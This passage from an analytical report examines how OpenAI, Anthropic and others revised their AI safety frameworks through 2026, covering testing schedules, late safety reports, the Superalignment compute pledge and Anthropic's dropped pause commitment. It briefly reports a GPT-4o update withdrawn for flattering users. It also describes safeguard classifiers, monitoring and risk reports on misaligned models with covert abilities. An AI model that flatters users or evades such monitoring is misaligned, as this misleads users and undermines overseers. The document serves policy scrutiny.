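Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, responded to the 2025 reports by saying that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In its revised framework, published within days of the reports, OpenAI explained that new training methods let it improve its models without starting from scratch, so it releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

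Under the framework, every new frontier model goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessors.

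This design is sensible as far as it goes. A test that took months to write in 2023 might take an afternoon to run in 2025, and repeating a full investigation after a minor update has little benefit. But automated tests find only the problems their designers thought to look for. That same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for flattering users, although it had done well on automated tests. The deep dives are supposed to check whether the automated scores are still reliable, but the framework calls only for "periodic" ones and mostly leaves it to the advisory group to request them. A company in a hurry could go a long time without one and still be following its rules.

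The testers told the Financial Times that they were short of resources as well as time, and automation does not fully account for this. If OpenAI had only been replacing slow manual work with faster software, the people doing the remaining manual work would probably have had enough time for it.

### A shorter list of dangers

The April 2025 revision also changed what OpenAI tests for. Until then, the company had rated each frontier model on four kinds of risk, including persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do. If a model still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards, OpenAI could not release it. The revision cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear risks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour to a list for further research, and removed persuasion from the framework.

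OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for the main list, which require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

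Those measures take effect only after release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be dangerous to particular groups, such as children and people under authoritarian governments. But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

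The anonymous researcher has a point. An AI system might affect an election through millions of conversations, and a test in which a few hundred people read its arguments doesn't reproduce that well. Yet Google later added manipulation to its own framework, so testing for something similar cannot be hopeless. No direct evidence supports Etzioni's suspicion about revenue, but persuasion was GPT-4o's worst category, rated "medium" by a narrow margin while all the others were rated "low". By dropping the category, OpenAI removed one way its rules might have blocked a later model.

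The change to fine-tuning drew less attention and is harder to define precisely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The 2023 framework called for tests on models fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question. The new framework still requires tests on a version that rarely refuses, which may take some extra training. But it mentions fine-tuning for a dangerous subject only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights.

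OpenAI seems to reason that a test should match what an attacker could do, and an attacker without the weights can't retrain the model at will. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, the framework can require new tests. This is a fair argument, but it assumes that nobody steals the weights. Skipping tests of fine-tuned models also gives up an early warning of what a model's successor may be able to do without fine-tuning. Adler was also right that OpenAI made the change "quietly". The framework's list of changes describes this part as providing "more detail" on elicitation and does not mention that anything became optional.

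OpenAI may have relaxed its testing in practice before it relaxed its written rules. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this kind of fine-tuning only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, released in January 2025, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI responded that there is no agreed standard for fine-tuning and that it documents what it does.

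### Late and missing reports

A company that publishes a system card weeks after releasing a model may still have done the tests on time. But outsiders can't check until the card is published, and by then millions of people may be using the model. In 2023, OpenAI and Google both promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
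|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 12 weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About 3 weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None at release |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 6 weeks later |

Google said that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. The distinction meant little in practice, because Google opened the model to anyone with a free account within days. The card it published in April was short and did not mention Google's safety framework.

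OpenAI said it did not publish a full safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. A full new report would add little if a model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed its tests. But OpenAI decides for itself which models count as frontier, and the report would have contained the evidence for that decision. Goldman and Kahn quote Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing.

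xAI released Grok 4 without any card. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but for six weeks nobody outside could see the results. xAI did better with Grok 4.1 in November 2025, when it published a card on the day of release, although the card contained nothing on whether the model could automate AI research.

In 2026 the largest gaps were at companies that had promised less. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for help with biological weapons or hacking in what DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had published about their flagship models. None of the three has a safety framework to weaken, but they save the cost of the tests, which adds to the pressure on companies that run them. Among companies that do publish, the main dispute of 2026 has been over how early they should have to do so.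 Some partners were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, weeks before its risk discussion appeared.

The link between late reports and competition is an inference. Writing a report takes little work compared with running the tests behind it, so postponing it saves almost nothing unless the tests or the analysis are unfinished. A late report is perhaps most useful as a sign that the company set the launch date without much regard for the safety work.

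### Anthropic's longer interval

A model can improve after its main training, through better tools or further fine-tuning, which makes earlier test results out of date. From 2023, Anthropic's framework required new tests after every three months of such improvements. In October 2024, the company extended this interval to six months. It still separately required new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power.

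According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time between two rounds, the change doubles the average time it goes unnoticed, from one and a half months to three.

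Anthropic loosened its testing schedule, but its explanation is convincing. Testers who spend every quarter rerunning old tests have no time to write the harder ones that a better model needs, and nothing public suggests that the old schedule was delaying a product. Anthropic chose to test less often so that it could test more thoroughly, while OpenAI wanted lighter tests that it could run for every release.

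The same revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, replacing it with a general requirement to match the effort an attacker would be likely to make. The company argued that specific methods go out of date, which is probably true of most testing methods. But this rule is harder to drop without loss, because an outsider with access to the accounts could have checked the 1% figure, while the new requirement is a matter of opinion.

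### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It set up a Superalignment team for this work, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) then cited six people familiar with the team's work, who agreed that it never got close to 20%. The team received a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more.

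*OpenAI #16*, by TheZvi, quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* article in which four people who had worked on or with the team estimated that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest and worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

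Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated. It applied to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it acquired later. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to calculate it. If OpenAI could do 100 units of computing in the first year and its capacity doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units over four years. If the pledge meant 20% of the original capacity each year, it would come to 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If the 20% was spread over the four years, at 5% of the original capacity each year, it would come to 20 units, or 1.3%. Under either reading, OpenAI could keep its pledge while giving the team far less than a fifth of its total computing power.

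The allocation could also have been back-loaded. Kahn's source said the team could have been due 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, and the *New Yorker*'s estimate for the team's short life would fit that pattern. The four years do not end until July 2027, so the low figure alone does not prove a breach. Murati's reported remark is more damaging because it suggests that management had no plan to catch up.

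In its defence, OpenAI also said it was still keeping its computing-power pledge when it answered a letter from senators about its safety commitments (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI now described the pledge as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years". The company said it had always meant safety work across the whole company, not one team's budget. The 2023 announcement partly supports this. It said that many teams would contribute, but it dedicated the computing power to controlling superhuman AI. Safety research in general is much broader and might include teaching today's chatbot which requests to refuse. OpenAI has published no figures showing whether it kept the pledge under either definition.

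The reasons for the shortfall are also in dispute. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI denies. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023. Sutskever voted that month to dismiss Altman as chief executive, Altman returned within days, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to win budget arguments. A sixth source said the shortage had been there from the start. Office politics probably made the shortage worse, but they do not explain why computing power was hard to get in the first place. Chips were scarce, and those given to long-term safety research could not also train the next product or serve customers.

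OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganisation that moved its researchers into the company's wider research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in this but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more influence on it. But once they share a budget with everyone else, it becomes much harder to tell how much of that budget goes to safety.

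The pledge had meanwhile helped OpenAI keep researchers who might otherwise have left. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Amodei's "race to the top" depends on the same effect, but OpenAI got much of the benefit from the announcement, before it had handed over the computing power.

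## Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind

In September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became dangerous before it had the safeguards to match, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards were ready. Keeping this promise could have cost far more than the computing power OpenAI had pledged two months earlier. For more than two years it was the best-known pause commitment in the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a promise to delay only in certain circumstances that depend on what its competitors are doing.

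### The rules of 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic modelled the policy on work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Each capability threshold required a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The name is based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

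- ASL-1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which knew some dangerous things but little that a search engine couldn't find.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.
- Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, but promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

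Each level included filters and other measures against misuse by customers, as well as security measures against theft of the model's weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any filters, so a dangerous model is a risk even if the company never releases it. The promise therefore covered training as well as release.

Anthropic also wanted some warning before a model crossed a threshold. It planned to run its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and a model passed only if another one trained with six times as much effective compute would probably still fall below the threshold. The next tests would therefore come before that sixfold margin ran out.

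Anthropic had to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

The policy had one exception, in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its own rules if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that more powerful AI could help prevent. Commercial competition alone would clearly not have met this condition. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the rules and make its case in public as far as it could.

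### Three revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. Under version 2.0, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and was putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception did not require a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, so an ordinary American competitor could trigger it.

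Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a risk that already existed. Suppose two companies sell models that can help an attacker build the same weapon. If either company withdraws its model, the attacker can use the other, so each company can truthfully say that its model makes almost no difference. But the attacker gets help only because both companies reason this way.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as "more flexible and nuanced" and said that the commitment itself remained. The change log reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has eleven entries for the October 2024 revision, but none of them mentions the new exception, which was arguably the most important loosening of that year.

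The same revision dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its reason for dropping the margin, a fair technical one, was that nobody could yet predict so precisely how much more capable a larger model would be. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, and instead had to argue from all its evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. This allowed better tests but left more to judgement.

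Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the next level's tests in advance, such as those for ASL-4 by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, since a model might know a great deal of biology and still be a poor independent researcher. Instead it promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument about levels is sound, but the old promise prevented Anthropic from having a very capable model before it had agreed what would count as too capable. The summary on Anthropic's web page mentions the new review but not the promise it replaced.

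On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

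Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from many people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. This is plausible, although a single thief could also give many people access by posting the weights online, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA had shown. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not have met the earlier standard by launch day, or could not have been sure of meeting it, though no public document confirms this. If so, Anthropic changed the requirement when keeping it might have delayed a product.

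Anthropic kept the same opening statement throughout these revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both begin by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The ASL-3 protections

Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections and still has them. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it applied the protections to the model as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

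The main protection is a pair of classifiers, one checking what the user writes and the other what the model answers. In the plans Anthropic published in October 2024, the second classifier updates its score as the model produces each piece of text, so it can cut off an answer halfway through. Slower monitoring covers finished conversations. A model that is cheap to run scans them and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic retrains the classifiers against it. The plans for protecting the model's weights included requiring more than one person to authorise access and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

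Anthropic's researchers found that an early version of the classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, but made the model refuse only slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs", and that the policy had pushed it to develop the classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it is believable, because a team that wants money for filters has a much stronger case if the next model cannot launch without them.

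Anthropic's promise to pause was never tested. Its safeguards were ready when it needed them, partly because of the narrower security standard. The safeguards for later levels would have been much harder to build.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from more demanding ones it recommends to the whole industry. The old commitment would have required Anthropic to meet the more demanding standards alone or pause.

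| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest safeguards | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without them | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Acceptable risk | "risks below acceptable levels" | Risks "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world" |
| Duty to delay | Whenever the required safeguards are missing | In two scenarios that depend on competitors |
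| Safeguards for future models | A required standard for each level | A "strong argument" that the risk is low |

The change in the second row drew less attention than the end of the pause commitment, but it affects nearly every decision under the policy. A fixed risk limit requires a company to stop when it exceeds the limit. If the company only has to weigh risks against benefits, it can justify almost any risk for a sufficiently useful model, and it makes that judgment about a model it sells.

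An appendix sets out three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic. Two concern "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
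- Competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything.

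Under the first scenario, a delay lasts no longer than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and its safeguards need a year of work, it can resume after four months. Under the second, a single careless competitor frees Anthropic from the duty to delay, even if all the others are careful.

Version 3.0 also reversed the burden of proof. Earlier versions required Anthropic to pause unless it could show that an exception applied, but now it has no duty to pause unless it has good evidence that one of the scenarios applies. For example, if Anthropic thought there was a 70% chance that no rival was close, it could carry on because that is hardly "clear evidence", whereas the old policy would have required it to stop.

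### What Anthropic still has to do

Anthropic kept or added several firm commitments. It must maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, although it can change the details. It must let employees report breaches anonymously, and it may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures.

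Anthropic's main new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, each report covers all its public models and the riskiest models it uses internally. Anthropic must explain how someone could cause a catastrophe with them, what it does to prevent that, how much risk remains and why it considers the risk worth taking. If an important part of its case is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe those rivals and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint some of the directors. In the October 2024 version, this argument appeared in a footnote.

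The risk reports are substantial. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models (models with harmful aims of their own) on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also has a section on how the analysis could be wrong and another in which Claude reviews it.

Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. By April 2026 it had achieved two easy early goals, launching some ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how long it keeps data. A more demanding goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as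 the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and reported on whether it had met it, but matching the bug bounty is at least a definite standard.

A target with a date can motivate engineers about as much as a launch requirement. But if Anthropic misses a target, it has to report the failure and can continue training.

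### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

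This argument resembles the two-company example, in which the only company to keep its safeguard earns just 4. But Anthropic was making a claim about the world's safety, not its own earnings. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the policy the argument recommends also lets Anthropic keep its customers. The argument also assumes that Anthropic's models are safer than the ones that would replace them, and that Anthropic's progress does not make rivals hurry.

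The company gave three more reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had done less than it had hoped. In 2023, Anthropic expected that by the time its models were very dangerous, the world would see the danger and help to coordinate a response. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published safety frameworks, but Anthropic saw little progress at the US federal level.
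- One company could not meet the highest security standards. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. The fifth should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic had already dealt with an ambiguous threshold in May 2025 by applying ASL-3 as a precaution. The security problem is more serious, because under the old policy a standard that nobody can meet could have meant an indefinite pause. Even so, a company without competitors could have waited for governments to help. The whole case therefore depends on competition, which Anthropic named in the policy itself as the reason for the change.

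Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, made a different argument, that a required pause creates perverse incentives. If a company must pause whenever it finds a model too dangerous, its staff have a reason to avoid that finding. They may interpret ambiguous results favorably, or define the required safeguards so that the company already meets them. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. If unfavorable findings don't automatically trigger a pause, the company may be more willing to publish them.

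Karnofsky's argument has some merit, and the narrowing of the security standard in May 2025 may be an example of what he describes. But the same incentive exists wherever failing a test is expensive. Car makers also want to pass their own crash tests, and the usual remedy is to have someone else run them. His argument supports giving independent assessors the power to stop a launch at least as strongly as it supports removing the promise to pause.

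### The case against

Critics had good reason to treat the promise as binding. Anthropic called it a commitment in successive versions of its policy and planned its finances to allow for a possible pause. In October 2023 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, defended such policies in an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that they were a more realistic route to a pause than demanding that everyone stop at once, because they specified when to stop and what would allow work to resume. People who accepted that argument had a reason to work for Anthropic, or to prefer it to its rivals.

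The critics' main objection is that a pause commitment matters only when keeping it hurts the company's business. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and outsiders wanted to know what it would do in exactly this kind of race. If a company can drop such a promise when competition becomes intense, the promise was only a forecast of how it would behave while competition was mild, and its next promises, including those in the appendix, deserve less trust.

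On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating junior AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. One can see this as honest planning, since it is better to admit early that a promise is unrealistic than to break it later. But it also means that Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was about to apply.

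Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told TIME he worried that the danger could grow without setting off an alarm if each report was only a little worse than the one before. A threshold with fixed consequences, by contrast, makes everyone notice that something has changed.

GovAI's mixed verdict on version 3.0 seems right. Outsiders now learn more about the risks Anthropic takes than they did under the old policy, and more than they learn from most of its competitors, but they can no longer expect Anthropic to stop because of what it finds. How much has been lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise, which nobody can now test.

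### The Pentagon dispute

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Amodei until the end of that week to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. The coincidence led some people to suspect that Anthropic had weakened its policy to please the government.

Hegseth's ultimatum probably did not cause Anthropic to drop the pause commitment. He wanted changes to the usage policy, a separate document, and dropping the commitment gave him nothing he had asked for. Two days later Anthropic rejected his demand. Work on version 3.0 was also well advanced by the time of the ultimatum. At least one goal in the new Roadmap is dated 19 February, five days earlier, and a rewrite of this size, published together with a first Risk Report, must have taken much longer than that. The dispute had been building for weeks and may have added to Anthropic's pessimism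 about regulation, but the political climate the company complained about long predated the dispute.

### Later versions and the November threshold

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside supervision. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Since version 3.4, in July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts part of a report.

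Version 3.4 also reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular security clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Now it need only show the complete report to 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted one. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Both reasons are plausible, and 200 is still a large number of people who could object.

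In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a well-supported team. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. This loosens the threshold because it is harder to meet, but Anthropic also tightened it by lowering the scale of disaster that counts, from "far beyond" the COVID-19 pandemic to comparable with it.

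The threshold for automated AI research matters most because it defines the "highly capable" models in the appendix, and it changed twice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the vague phrase about compressing two years of progress into one. A company's models now cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly improvement. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the pace.

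Version 3.1 compared the actual pace of progress only with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 1 unit of progress a year, and progress would by now have slowed to 0.5 without AI, but AI has kept it at 1. The pace is then twice what it would be without AI, which is enough to meet the threshold in version 3.1. Version 3.4 requires 2 units a year, so the pace would still have to double.

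Anthropic explained, reasonably, that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not AI that merely offsets a slowdown. But the new definition was harder to meet than the old one, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. Anthropic also believed that its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast. A commercial motive is unlikely, though, because crossing the threshold would not have required Anthropic to stop selling anything.

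In an outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

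Readers cannot easily check this for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up. Competition therefore limits the new safeguard as well. Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain itself, and the most important parts of the explanation are trade secrets. (They might also be dangerous to publish, for the same reason that they are valuable.)

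On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for a planned share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

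Version 2.2 had a very similar threshold. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to have security at ASL-4 or higher, strong enough to resist hackers working for a state, or else pause training. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans, which include ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and detailed records of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of sabotage. Security against state hackers is now a recommendation to the industry.

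The appendix probably does not require a delay either. With OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. There is also no strong evidence that all of its competitors can show they have contained the risk.

Anthropic slowed down anyway, postponing its next big training run on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also stopped the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote in the announcement that pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause when no rule requires it. Anthropic is also free to decide when such a pause ends.

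## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

Several safety frameworks besides Anthropic's contain a competitor clause, which allows or requires the company to change its safeguards according to what rivals do. Most of these clauses let a company use weaker safeguards when a rival does. They spread in the year after sixteen companies promised, without any such condition, to hold back models they could not make safe.

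### The Seoul commitments

The signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

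The commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals break the same promise. But each company sets its own thresholds and may consider "other relevant risk factors", which could include rivals' products. The companies also expected to change their methods and promised to publish the changes with reasons.

The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that February, Amazon on the day the summit opened. xAI had only a draft by then and published the full version in August. Naver, G42 and Cohere have also published frameworks. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on METR's 2025 list.

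*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts six companies whose safety frameworks compare their models' risks with those of rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count is slightly generous. Amazon's framework, for example, mentions only "publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models. OpenAI and Google had no such comparison in their first frameworks, but both added one in their second.

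### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could help an expert create a dangerous new biological weapon. OpenAI has not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for such a model, and must halt development until it has.

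The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, on four conditions:

- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
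- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

Under these limits, OpenAI cannot use a rival's carelessness about hacking to justify weakening its own protections against biological weapons, and it must always stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI does not define "meaningfully" or say how much more protective it must remain. It sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement and does not say who would receive the supporting information. It also does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

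The clause drew criticism at once. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. OpenAI says its safeguards can do less to reduce the danger when a rival's model is unprotected, so a commercial motive remains an inference. Williams and colleagues found no framework that gave competitive disadvantage as a reason, although they note that safeguards take time and money.

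A less noticed passage lets OpenAI consider rivals' models even if none of the four conditions is met. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the dangerous models that other companies have already released and how well those companies seem to protect them. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. A rival's poor safeguards could therefore help OpenAI justify a launch without formally lowering any requirement, and so without an announcement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

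The April 2025 text still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework has no competitor clause, and it requires OpenAI to keep risks within "acceptable levels" and publish material changes to the document, with reasons, within 30 days. But OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the older framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

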